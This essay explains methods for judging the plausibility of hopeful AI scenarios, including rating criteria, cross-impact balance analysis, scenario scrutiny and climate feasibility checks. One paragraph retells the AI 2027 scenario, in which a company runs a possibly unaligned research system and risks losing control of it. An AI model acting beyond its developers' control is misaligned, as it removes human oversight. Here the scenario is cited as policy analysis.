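Two people who apply a clear criterion to the same scenario should usually get the same result. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) took criteria for a good scenario from the research literature, added creativity as a criterion, and built a method for rating scenarios used in crisis management. Before using the method on their own data, they tried it out with scholars and practitioners to measure how closely different people's ratings matched (inter-rater reliability).

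Raw agreement is a misleading measure of this because judges can agree by chance. Suppose two judges each call 80% of scenarios plausible at random. They will both say "plausible" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "implausible" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68% of scenarios. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two judges actually agree on 80% of scenarios, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

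A reliable method removes random disagreement between judges but not the mistakes they share, so judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The NASA leaders who rejected the private-spaceflight scenarios, for example, largely agreed with one another.

Adding creativity also makes more sense for crisis managers than for readers of AI scenarios. A crisis team that rehearses only the floods it has already had will be badly prepared, so it needs to consider unfamiliar events. Positive AI scenarios rarely lack imagination. It is better to keep the scores for creativity and plausibility separate, because adding them together would let a vivid story make up for missing evidence.

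Rating the hopeful scenario alongside its alternatives also helps, because someone who judges only the best case can't tell whether they are being softer or harder on it than they would be on the others. In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami compared best-case, worst-case and baseline scenarios about migration on completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency, and found that quality differed between the types.

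Sometimes judges disagree because they know different things. Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016) describe a "plausibility gap" between scientists and laypeople, using the example of climate change, where many people find it implausible that humans can affect the climate. Scientists have most of the evidence in that case, so it would make no sense to average the two opinions. With AI scenarios it is harder to tell who knows more, because the scenarios usually cross several fields. A machine-learning researcher is a layperson about drug trials, and a cancer specialist may know little about machine learning.

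### Plausibility as a relation

Urueña's *Understanding “plausibility”* starts from this dependence on the judge, treating plausibility as a relation between a scenario and the people who assess it. The paper describes two purposes for assessing plausibility. The limiting purpose is to rule out scenarios that don't deserve attention. The enabling purpose is to make people spell out what they assume about the present by asking "could this happen?" A scenario that fails can be as useful for the second purpose as one that passes, provided people find out why it failed.

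Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, develops the idea in reply to Nordmann. Nordmann had warned that talk about the future can make one vision look inevitable, distract people from the present and give them an illusion of control. Urueña accepts much of this, but argues that the warnings apply to some uses of the future more than others. He considers the most defensible use to be one where a wide range of people openly argue about whether a future is plausible and whether they want it.

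*Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes a similar attempt. The NanoFutures project at Arizona State University developed visions of a world with nanotechnology, asked the public which they preferred, and used the preferences to refine the visions. This is an attractive way to involve people in decisions about a technology, but it needs care as a test of plausibility, because editing a vision to people's liking may make it more popular without making it more believable.

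A relational account can still distinguish better judgments of plausibility from worse ones, because people differ in how well informed they are and in whether they have reasons for their views. Without that distinction, a room full of enthusiasts could call their own scenario plausible and nobody could say they were wrong, which is the standing worry about such an account. So a verdict should record who the judges were, what they knew, and which step they argued about.

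### The criteria compared

The last column of this table is a judgement about how the criteria would behave in practice, and not a set of measured results.

| Criterion | What it tests | Evidence it needs | Would two judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It can happen" (*Polyscene*) | Whether anything rules the scenario out | Logic and basic science | Usually, because nearly everything passes |
| Sufficient plausibility (Wiek and colleagues) | Whether there is enough evidence that the events could occur | Precedents, current examples, prototypes, theory | Often on whether a precedent exists, less often on whether it is close enough |
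| Fit with what the reader knows (Connell) | Whether the events connect | Background knowledge and a stated cause for each step | Only if they know similar things |
| Stability across formats (suggested by Schmidt-Scheele) | Whether belief depends on how the author built the scenario | Judgements of the same claims as a story and as a list | Uncertain, and each may disagree with themselves |
| Rated quality (Curnin and colleagues) | Several qualities, including creativity | Scores from several trained people | Measurable, which is the method's main attraction |
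| Survival of open argument (Urueña) | Whether people with different knowledge accept it | A record of objections and replies | Not always, but they should agree on where they differ |
| Consistency | Whether the parts fit together | Comparison of the claims with one another | Mostly, if the claims are precise |
| Desirability | Whether people want the outcome | A stated standard, or a survey | Often not, since values differ |

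Sufficient plausibility is the best main criterion of these because it gives the judge something to look for. The psychological criteria work better as checks on the judge. Open argument is slow and takes a lot of effort, so it makes sense to save it for the assumptions that decide the outcome.

### "By 2035 AI has cured most cancers"

A sentence like this could appear in almost any positive scenario, but it is too vague to test. "Most cancers" might mean most patients or most of the hundreds of types of cancer, many of them rare. "Cured" is also vague. In the United States, well over half the people diagnosed with cancer already live for at least five years, so if that counts as a cure, the sentence is nearly true today, without much help from AI. The author presumably means something stronger, for example that by the end of 2035 doctors can cure most patients whose cancer has spread, mainly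 with treatments that AI systems found.

No known law of nature rules out this version, but the evidence is mixed on the indications of plausibility from Wiek and colleagues. There are precedents for parts of it. Childhood leukaemia killed nearly every patient in the 1950s, and doctors in rich countries now cure most cases. They can also cure most testicular cancer, even after it has spread. But these successes came one disease at a time, over decades. There is no current example, because no country can cure most cancers that have spread. A convincing prototype would be one treatment, found mainly by AI, that cured one such cancer in a proper trial. Theory gives some support for faster drug discovery, but much less for the idea that a single burst of discovery would work on hundreds of different diseases.

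If "cured" means that a patient shows no sign of disease five years after treatment, anyone who counts as cured at the end of 2035 must have been treated by the end of 2030. As of December 2026, that leaves about four years to find the treatments, test them and get them to most patients. Better AI could cut the time needed to find them to almost nothing, but it wouldn't shorten the five-year wait. Doctors might come to trust an earlier sign, such as the absence of tumour DNA in the blood. That would help a good deal, but it would add another critical assumption to the scenario, which should be stated.

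The psychological criteria help explain why the sentence seems more believable than this. People easily connect a very intelligent system with finding a cure, but they don't think of trials, factories and follow-up appointments unless somebody mentions them. An oncologist would mention them at once. An AI researcher might reply that the oncologist has outdated AI in mind. If they argued it out, they would probably find that they disagree only about how much of the delay in medicine comes from thinking and how much from waiting to see what happens to patients, which is a far better question than whether the original sentence is plausible.

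Desirability adds nothing here. Nearly everyone has wanted a cure for cancer for a very long time.

So the strong version is not sufficiently plausible, mainly because of "most" and "2035". A weaker claim, that by 2035 AI has found cures for several cancers that are usually fatal today, is considerably more plausible. It would still be a good outcome, and many scenarios could use it without changing the rest of the plot.

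### When nothing like it has happened before

"It has happened before" transfers badly to AI because the central events, such as the arrival of AGI, have never happened. A strict judge will therefore reject every scenario that contains AGI, the terrible ones included. A lenient judge will accept the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, and then everything passes. Selin's nanotechnology project ran into a version of the same difficulty, since the past is a poor guide to a technology that is still emerging. (Whether plausibility tests favour the familiar in general is a larger charge.)

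The criterion "It is happening somewhere else now" is not much better. People in Phoenix can look at Windhoek, but there is no other world with AGI to look at. The nearest substitute is to look at early adopters. If AI is supposed to transform every office by 2032, the companies that adopted it first should already show some of the change. Those companies may be unusual, and the scenario's author should say how.

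Where a scenario has no precedent, the best substitute is an account of what limits the speed of each step. The author lists the steps between today and the outcome, says how long each takes now and why, and then says which of those reasons AI removes. In the cancer example, AI removes much of the search for molecules but little of the wait for results. People who know about individual steps can check this account without having a view on the whole scenario. The list has to be complete, though, and outsiders tend to leave out the boring steps.

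Prototypes also transfer fairly well, if the author describes how the demonstration differs from the claim. An AI system that gives good advice to a thousand volunteers in one hospital is evidence for the free AI doctor. It is weaker evidence that the system would work for patients who lie, on phones with bad cameras, or in countries with no clinics to carry out the advice.

Much of any AI scenario is about things other than AI, such as parliaments, hospitals, power stations and budgets. For these, whether something similar has happened before is as useful a test as ever. An author who says that forty countries will agree on a common drug regulator within two years can't defend that claim by saying that AI is unprecedented without explaining how AI would change the negotiations.

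A judge should also record how good the underlying knowledge is. Derbyshire and colleagues note that current risk assessment frameworks require every probability to come with an assessment of the strength of the knowledge behind it. They cite a literature review that concluded that plausibility combines likelihood with a judgement about the supporting knowledge. A scenario judged plausible on strong evidence calls for different behaviour from one judged plausible when little is known, which is the usual verdict on AGI.

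Where knowledge is that weak, it helps to name a signpost, an observable event that shows whether the world is moving towards the scenario. For the strong cancer claim, the signpost might be a treatment, found mainly by AI, that leaves most patients in a trial for advanced pancreatic cancer with no detectable disease by the end of 2028. If nothing like this has happened by then, readers can judge the scenario less plausible without waiting seven more years for its deadline.

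## Check that the parts fit together

AI scenarios can combine claims that conflict, much like Phoenix's green lawns and halved water use. Suppose that in one scenario, a treaty freezes AI at roughly its current level in 2029, and by 2034 AI has found cures for several cancers. If the cures need stronger systems than the treaty allows, the two can't both happen as described. An exemption for medical research might resolve the conflict, but the scenario needs to include it, because people could also use the exemption to get around the treaty.

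Many contradictions are harder to spot because they run through several linked steps. Cross-impact balance analysis finds them by turning the story into a table of scores. Scenario scrutiny means working through the story itself to find where people stop behaving as they probably would.

### Cross-impact balance analysis

Ten factors can affect one another in 90 ways, because each can act on the nine others. If each factor can turn out in three ways, there are about 59,000 combinations of outcomes. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, uses these figures to question whether anyone can build a consistent scenario of even modest size in their head. He cites the psychologist George Miller, who concluded that people can reliably handle about seven interacting items at once, though later research suggests that even seven is too many.

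Weimer-Jehle developed his alternative in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets. The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart institute that maintains the software, lists later projects on subjects as different as childhood obesity and Lima's water supply.

The analyst first lists the factors that matter and the states each can take, such as a low, medium or high oil price. People who know the subject then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, usually from −3 to +3. They can base the scores on published research, expert consultations or "experienced estimation", according to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*. A scenario consists of one chosen state for each factor.

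To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the support that every state receives from the chosen states of the other factors. The scenario is consistent only if each chosen state has the highest total for its factor or ties for the highest. Let C(zᵢ, l) be the score that the chosen state of factor i gives to state l of factor j. The total support for l is θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ C(zᵢ, l), and the scenario passes if θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every factor j and every state l. Only the relative size of the scores matters, so doubling all of them doesn't change the result.

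*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates the rule with five people who may agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Suppose Tom is indifferent, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree. Helen's agreement gives Tom +3 towards agreeing, because he thinks highly of her, and Max's disagreement gives him −2. His total for agreeing is +1, which is higher than the 0 for indifference, so Tom should agree and the scenario fails. Nancy should also agree, though the scenario has her disagreeing.

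The obvious repair is to let Tom and Nancy agree. But Max listens to both of them, so now he should agree too. Ray likes to contradict Max, so he switches to disagreeing. Helen follows Ray, and Tom follows Helen, so Tom ends up disagreeing. Their opinions fit together only after these changes. In the same way, an author who fixes one hole in a scenario can easily open another several steps away.

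Of the 243 possible combinations of opinions in this group, only two are consistent. Larger models can also rule out most combinations. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of the world in 2040 with 11 factors, which have 45 possible states in total. These states form 4.05 million combinations, of which only a very small number are stable.

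### A deal that undermines itself

The method is easier to judge when applied to a story about AI. Suppose the story depends on whether the United States and China have a verified deal to limit AI development, whether progress is slow or fast, and whether researchers solve alignment in time. A hopeful author wants the deal, slow progress and solved alignment.

The scores, also invented, rest on simple assumptions. A deal slows progress a lot (+2) and helps alignment a little (+1), because the two countries share safety research. Slow progress also helps alignment a little (+1), because researchers have more time, but it makes the deal seem less urgent (−1). Solved alignment makes slow progress less likely (−1), because companies see less reason to hold back. It has no effect on the deal. Opposite states get opposite scores, so a deal gives fast progress −2, and having no deal gives slow progress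 −2.

| Source of support | Verified deal | Slow progress | Alignment solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified deal | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | −1 | – | +1 |
| Alignment solved | 0 | −1 | – |
| Total | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Total with a standing verification body | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Slow progress and solved alignment both pass, since their opposites total −1 and −2. But the deal totals −1 and "no deal" totals +1, because governments lose interest in the deal when it works well. The all-good combination therefore fails.

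The all-bad combination fails too, because fast progress frightens governments into making a deal. All eight combinations fail. With these scores, support for a deal depends only on the speed of progress, and governments keep a deal only while progress is fast. But a deal is also the strongest influence on progress, and it slows progress down. So governments sign a deal, progress slows, they let the deal lapse, progress speeds up again and they sign another. Weimer-Jehle proves that every table of scores leads to at least one consistent scenario or repeating cycle, and here there is only a cycle. The good outcome could still happen, but only temporarily.

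A standing verification body would have its own staff and budget, and would inspect data centres whether or not governments were worried that year. If including one adds 2 to the deal's score and so subtracts 2 from that of "no deal", the deal's total rises to +1, "no deal" falls to −1, and the all-good combination holds. If the effect were only 1 point each way, the two states would tie at 0. The combination would still hold, but any small change in the scores against the deal would break it.

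With the body in place, the all-good combination is the only consistent one of the eight, which should make the author suspicious. The good outcome looks inevitable only because the example assumes the body exists, and somebody has to fund it. Suppose the body becomes a fourth factor, which the deal supports (+2) and slow progress weakens (−1), because governments cut the budget of inspectors who find no violations. The all-good combination is still consistent, but so is the all-bad one, with no deal, fast progress, unsolved alignment and no inspectors.

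Weimer-Jehle shows that when opposite states always give and receive opposite scores, the mirror image of any consistent scenario is also consistent. So if a table scored this way shows that a good world would sustain itself once it existed, it also shows that the corresponding bad world would. To favour the good world, the scenario's author needs an asymmetry, such as an inspectorate that is harder to abolish than to create. Readers can then ask whether governments really find it hard to abolish inspectorates.

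### Whose scores?

Someone might argue instead that slow progress helps a deal, because calmer politicians negotiate better. If that −1 becomes +1, the all-good combination holds without any verification body, and the all-bad one still holds. The verdict on the whole scenario can therefore depend on a single score based on an opinion about politics.

This is the method's main weakness. In his 2023 book, Weimer-Jehle acknowledges, among other limitations, that the data remain partly subjective and that the method studies "mental models of reality" rather than reality itself. But people who build scenarios by intuition rely on the same opinions without writing them down. With a table, critics can at least point to the number they reject and check whether changing it alters the result.

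Ross and Ross (2026) note in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* that when experts work as a group, a majority or a few dominant people can decide the scores, and records rarely show who disagreed. One remedy is for each expert to fill in a separate table. If the scenario passes on four tables out of five, it is worth asking the fifth expert why it failed on theirs.

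In a more ambitious attempt, Ross and Ross had one AI model play five experts, who argued about Germany's energy transition to 2050 and agreed on scores for 15 factors with three states each. A full table of that size has 1,890 scores, which makes using a model appealing. Anyone can look up why the panel chose a particular score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. This makes the reasoning much easier to check, but five characters played by one model are likely to share its blind spots.

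Ross and Ross handle uncertainty more convincingly. The simulated panel gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5, and the software then varied the scores at random, moving the least certain ones most. It also added random shocks to the whole table. Ross and Ross measure robustness as the share of runs in which a scenario stays consistent. Anyone with a small table can do a rough version by hand. In the deal example with the standing verification body, the good outcome survives only through a tie if slow progress counts −2 against the deal, and it fails at −3. The scenario's author therefore needs to defend the claim that complacency is a mild problem, and can worry less about exactly how much having more time helps alignment.

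Readers can also apply the method to a finished story. Weimer-Jehle's book includes a procedure for this, in which the reader reconstructs the factors and their states from the text, fills in the table and runs the check. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) did this with the widely used emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They also worried that writers who rely on intuition consider too narrow a range of futures. Since the software can check every combination, it may find a consistent good outcome that the scenario's author never thought of.

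### Ruling out combinations by judgement

A less formal check is to discard pairs of claims that seem incompatible. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* began with nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international safety agreement existed. These give 512 combinations. The team crossed out pairs and triplets that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories.

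It is easy to mistake an unlikely combination for a contradictory one, as the team did when it ruled out an American–Chinese AI arms race without automated AI research. It reasoned that AI would probably not become such a high national priority without that automation. But governments can spend heavily on a technology long before it works because they expect it to, so such a race is possible, even if it may be unlikely.

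The team also dropped worlds in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cause no large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because space was limited and stories about misuse were more relevant to policy, which is a reasonable choice for a team advising governments. But a reader who took the published set as a complete list of consistent scenarios would wrongly conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse. The Centre for Future Generations explains these choices and acknowledges that judgements of plausibility differ from person to person. Many published sets of scenarios come with no such explanation, so the absence of a good outcome from a set is poor evidence that the outcome is inconsistent.

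### What happens next?

Tables of scores handle dates badly. The deal example shows that a verification body would help, but not whether anybody could set one up in time. Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can pass the numerical test and still not make complete sense as a story.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes testing a policy proposal by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what everyone else is doing. If some actor hasn't, the story should explain why.

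The equilibrium question resembles Weimer-Jehle's rule, under which a scenario is consistent only if no factor would change state while the others stayed the same. (His book has an appendix on the analogy with game theory.) But the equilibrium question deals with people and their reasons, so it can catch problems that nobody thought to include as factors.

Suppose a health ministry launches the free AI doctor in 2033 but leaves hospital budgets alone. Because advice is now free, people ask about every ache, and a careful AI doctor sends some of them for scans. Hospitals have no extra money for these scans, so within a year the queues are longer than before, and the ministry is tempted to have the AI doctor refer fewer people. An author who ends the story at the launch will miss this problem. The scenario can still be plausible if it includes money for scanners, or an AI doctor good enough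 to need fewer scans.

### The weaknesses it exposes

Some proposals turn out to have very little content. AI Futures Project calls these "applause lights", and gives the example of someone who wants "democratic, multinational" development of AGI but has no idea what that would involve. Trying to write the scene in which the countries vote would soon reveal this, and might also help the person work out a real proposal.

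Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. A scenario might have governments retrain workers who lose their jobs to AGI, because past machines created some jobs as they destroyed others. The analogy fails if AGI can also do the jobs that people are retraining for. If displaced office workers move into manual trades, or into jobs where customers want a human being, the writer has to say how many such jobs exist and how long automated researchers will take to build good robots.

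A goal can also be mistaken for an ending. Many AI strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the group quotes the essayist Gwern's response, "Then what?" If China is a year behind, the winner could spend that year sabotaging China's projects, offering to share the technology, or simply enjoying the economic growth. Aiming to win the race doesn't settle which of these to do. Positive scenarios that end when researchers solve alignment have a similar problem, because somebody still has to decide who controls the aligned systems.

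Scenarios often make hidden optimistic assumptions by leaving out things people would be likely to do. For example, an author may have rival countries sign a safety agreement and keep to it, even though they were racing a chapter earlier and would probably be looking for ways out. The group suggests testing such stories by asking what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, or if the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator. If AGI takes longer to arrive, China may have time to build its own supply of advanced chips, which would weaken any plan that relies on cutting it off from foreign ones.

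A sensible policy can also miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company uses a system called Agent-4 to do AI research 50 times faster, without knowing whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The American company can carry on and risk losing control of Agent-4, or stop and give up its lead. A law making developers liable for harm might have prevented some risky product releases earlier in the story, but it wouldn't resolve this dilemma.

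The liability example is only a limited objection to modest policies, because someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI expects a different scenario, in which courts still work and companies fear lawsuits. A modest policy also doesn't have to solve every problem. AI Futures Project accepts both points. It suggests that supporters of a modest policy write a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then ask how far they had to depart from what they normally expect.

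### A pause without inspectors

The group found an inconsistency in its own work while writing a scenario of what the American government should do, the project that led to *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder, an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers. But a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify that both sides were complying, and much of that technology did not exist. So the writers added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

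Adding this event to rescue the plot seems fair, though such additions can be a cheat. People could start on it now, and the group says that it changed its current policy priorities as a result. But the scenario now depends on another critical assumption, that somebody will fund the programme and it will succeed before the pause begins.

Readers might never have noticed the gap without the details. "Agree on a verified pause" is a coherent sentence, and any reader can imagine that the verification exists. The problem only becomes obvious when the negotiators meet in a particular year and one of them asks how the inspections will work.

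### Governments that act against their interests

A reader of the group's article objected that the equilibrium question is useless with leaders like Donald Trump, citing tariffs and incoherent export controls as decisions driven by ego or whim. The reader added that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television, American AI policy would change greatly even though neither country's interests had changed.

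AI Futures Project replied that the question was a "sanity check" and did not claim that the world is in equilibrium. Needing a major actor to behave very differently from its incentives counts against a plan, but does not necessarily rule the plan out. For example, an author could argue that a president will probably act irrationally in exactly the way the plan requires.

The reply is right about plans that need irrational behaviour, but a plan can also depend on everyone being sensible. A pause that would collapse after one insult isn't robust, however well it serves both countries. So it makes sense to go through the scenario twice, once with governments that follow their interests and once with a leader who doesn't.

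It also matters whose interests the author has in mind. A tariff may hurt a country and still help the politician who imposes it, so some apparently irrational decisions make sense once the story includes elections and party donors. But an author can find some incentive for almost anything, so it helps to write down what each actor wants before writing what they do.

Another commenter asked who has the authority to act. Stories often assume that somebody can order a pause, overrule the companies that object and punish anyone who ignores the order. If nobody has that authority, the incentives hardly matter. In the AI doctor story, even a minister who badly wants the service may need a medical regulator's approval, and the regulator may have no legal way to license a doctor that isn't a person.

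### The costs of telling it as a story

AI Futures Project compares its test to asking building firms for a blueprint when they bid for a contract. A good blueprint doesn't mean the firm should win, but it helps identify unrealistic bids. The group thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none.

The group also admits several drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on specifics because a story doesn't show which details matter or how confident the author is in each. Writing that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" would be awkward, so in the story it either happens or doesn't. Footnotes can help, as can a short list of the main ideas for officials without time to read the whole story.

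Writing a scenario can make its author too confident, partly because a future is easier to believe in once somebody has described it in detail. The author may also overlook the confusing parts. The group thinks outside reviewers can catch some of these problems, and that confusion is even easier to miss in abstract arguments. The claim about abstract arguments is plausible, but the article includes no measurements to support it.

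The group thinks relying too much on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk. Even an author's best guess may be unlikely, so a policy should also work in other plausible worlds. The usual remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting conditions. For a positive scenario, at least one should assume that alignment is harder than the author hopes.

### Consistent and false

Both tests can be too strict about change. The numerical one looks for combinations that could last, but much of what matters in an AI scenario may happen in the transitions between them. A world with superhuman AI and no laws to deal with it may be unstable and still exist for two important years. Ross and Ross acknowledge that current versions of the method don't explicitly model this kind of break from one regime to another. So when a combination fails, the scenario's author can still defend it as a temporary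 phase, provided they explain how it ends.

A scenario can pass this check and still be false. The example of the five acquaintances has two consistent outcomes. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Both outcomes satisfy every score in the table, but at most one can be true of the group at a given time. To find out whether either is true, someone would have to ask the acquaintances themselves.

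## Check the scenario against outside evidence

An internally consistent scenario can still require something the world can't supply, or can't supply in time. To check for this, readers have to compare each critical assumption with facts the author didn't invent: what physics allows, how fast similar things have changed, whether anyone has done something comparable before, and what the people involved want and can afford. Climate researchers have had the most practice at this, because they have argued for decades about whether the world could carry out the more hopeful climate scenarios.

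These checks can give very different results for the same story. Suppose all eight billion people consult the free AI doctor once a month, and each consultation uses 100 watt-hours of electricity, a deliberately high guess. The total is about 10 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.03% of the world's electricity, so power supply is no obstacle. Permission to prescribe is a bigger obstacle. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Utah began a pilot in October 2026 in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The pilot is a precedent, but for the story to come true, nearly every country would have to allow the same for nearly every illness within ten years.

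Motives and means depend on who is supposed to act. Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, recommend asking what is feasible, when and where, and for whom, and then comparing the burden of each action with the actor's capacity to bear it. Norway could pay for a national AI doctor out of its health budget. Malawi has more reason to want an AI doctor because it has far fewer human doctors, but it has much less money. An author who writes only that "governments provide the service" overlooks this difference.

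### Scoring hopeful climate scenarios

Most scenarios for limiting global warming come from computer models called integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy, land use and emissions. Given a target, such a model searches for a cheap way to reach it, and the result may be one that no parliament would vote for. The energy researcher Jessica Jewell complains in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures* (2026) that climate policy relies on scenarios in which technologies grow at whatever speed the target requires.

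In *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021) built a scoring system to show where such scenarios assume too much. It has 24 indicators in five categories: geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. They set two thresholds for each indicator to rate each decade of a scenario as low, medium or high concern. According to a policy brief from IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where several of them work, researchers have already documented low-concern changes and can plausibly extrapolate to medium-concern ones, while high-concern changes are unprecedented and speculative.

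| What the scenario requires within ten years | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in wind's or solar's share of electricity | 10 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Rise in nuclear power's share of electricity | 5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Economic output lost compared with no new climate policy | 5% | 10% |
| Coal power that closes early | 20% | 50% |
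| Fall in total energy demand | 10% | 20% |

The team took thresholds from historical data where it could find any. It based the threshold for lost output on an analogy with spending during the Covid pandemic, and it acknowledges that there is little evidence on changes in behaviour or on technologies that barely exist yet. The institutional test rates concern as high when a region with weak government, below 0.6 on a governance index, has to cut its emissions per person by more than 20% in a decade.

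Brutschin and colleagues applied the system to scenarios from a 2018 IPCC report, including 90 that meet the 1.5°C warming target, some after first overshooting it. Physical limits and technology raised few major concerns. Some scenarios came close to the highest estimates of how much energy the world could get from plants, but none exceeded the technical potential of wind or sunlight. The main concern was whether governments could manage the fast emissions cuts in many scenarios, particularly in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Delaying action also made the overall scores worse.

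People who write AI scenarios may well have the same blind spot. They tend to know more about chips than about health ministries, just as the climate modellers knew much more about power stations than about civil servants. A reader with limited time should probably start by checking the scenario's assumptions about institutions.

The low scores for social change are less trustworthy because few of the scenarios relied on people changing how they live, and only 64 reported at least five of the seven indicators for it. A scenario can look easy to achieve partly because it leaves out the difficult changes.

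Combining the scores causes another problem. Brutschin and colleagues use a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so that a good result in one dimension makes up less for a bad one in another. That works when high scores are good, as in the Human Development Index. If 1 means low concern and 3 means high concern, it does the reverse: scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a geometric mean of about 1.32, so the one serious obstacle counts for less. An AI scenario with three easy critical assumptions and one hopeless one isn't "fairly easy", because it fails. It is safer to report the worst score than any average. (Brutschin and colleagues don't offer their scores as a final verdict, and they provide an online tool in which anyone can change the thresholds.)

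### Has anyone started building it?

*Scenario Evaluation Criteria* (Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) provides climate modellers with a shared set of checks in a machine-readable form, so that different research groups can apply the same standards. The IAM Consortium's *Types* page explains what it means to fail each kind of check. A scenario that disagrees with historical data is impossible, often because it is old and events have since gone differently. One that exceeds announced projects and normal growth rates isn't strictly impossible, but it would need an unconventional effort. One that exceeds sustainability limits, for example by storing too much carbon underground, is undesirable. Critics of AI scenarios would argue less if they said which of these three objections they were making.

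A climate scenario fails the historical check if, for example, its figure for the world's coal use in 2020 is more than 20% off. AI scenarios go out of date much faster than climate ones, so it makes sense to check what they said about years that have already passed before arguing about 2035.

The modellers judge scenarios for 2030 mostly by lead times. The IAM Consortium's *Summary* of the rules notes that a nuclear plant takes at least five years to plan and build, so one that nobody has announced won't be running by then. The modellers record high concern when a scenario's nuclear capacity exceeds the International Atomic Energy Agency's highest estimate for 2030, 461 gigawatts, by more than 10%, which puts the limit at about 507 gigawatts. An AI scenario in which new reactors for data centres double the world's nuclear capacity by 2030, from roughly 375 gigawatts to 750, would fail this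 check by a wide margin, however good the AI is. The rule for solar power is looser because solar farms are quick to build. A scenario can include more than double the solar growth that market analysts expect before the modellers record high concern.

The same reasoning applies to institutions. If a scenario has inspectors visiting AI data centres in 2029, somebody should soon be hiring and training them, and their equipment should at least exist as a prototype.

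Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, point out a weakness in fixed thresholds: whoever sets one has to know the combined effect of everything that helps or hinders the change. For example, a ceiling on carbon prices based on their economic effects leaves out voters who oppose the tax. Jewell and Cherp prefer to look at whole cases from the past, in which all these factors were present.

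### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and some colleagues in Israel were writing a school textbook, and they guessed that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar groups had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished, and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he guessed about two years for his own team, and the book ended up taking eight.

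Kahneman called the team's guess an inside view, because it came from the details of their own plan. The expert's figures were an outside view, because they came from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill. Most AI scenarios are inside views, since the author explains step by step how things could go.

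An outside view has its own gap. It can show that similar books took seven years without showing why, so it can't settle whether a better word processor would have helped. Jewell and Cherp, who define feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions", combine the two views in five steps:

1. Define exactly what has to happen, where and by when.
2. Find past cases with similar outcomes and similar causes.
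3. Measure all of them on the same scale, adjusting for size.
4. Plot the results against whatever affected them, such as how big the country was.
5. Place the new case among the old ones and explain any gap.

One example is the decline of coal, oil and gas in electricity generation. Fossil fuels have never declined worldwide as fast as hopeful scenarios require, so researchers looked at countries and regions instead. They measured each ten-year decline as a share of total electricity supply. They excluded very small countries, which are poor guides to the whole world, and declines caused by war or economic collapse, which are not part of any climate plan. The resulting chart has areas with many precedents, areas with a few and areas with none. A target in an area with no precedents may still be achievable, but its supporters have to explain what would be different.

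Even a few cases can help if the reader examines them closely. In one Australian plan, coal power first falls about as fast as it did in Britain from 1988 to 1998, and later about as fast as it did there from 2007 to 2017. But Britain's decline stalled for years between those periods, and its electricity use was falling during the second, which the Australian planners don't expect in their own country. France phased out oil-fired power at a similar speed in the 1970s and 1980s, but mainly by building nuclear plants, which the Australian plan doesn't include. So there are precedents for the speed of each phase, but not for the plan as a whole.

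Choosing comparison cases is the hardest step. Close matches are rare, and loose ones are difficult to defend. Researchers who judged the European Union's plans for hydrogen, for example, used cases as varied as nuclear weapons and high-speed railways. Jewell and Cherp advise looking for cases that involve the same broad kind of process, but they offer no fail-safe method.

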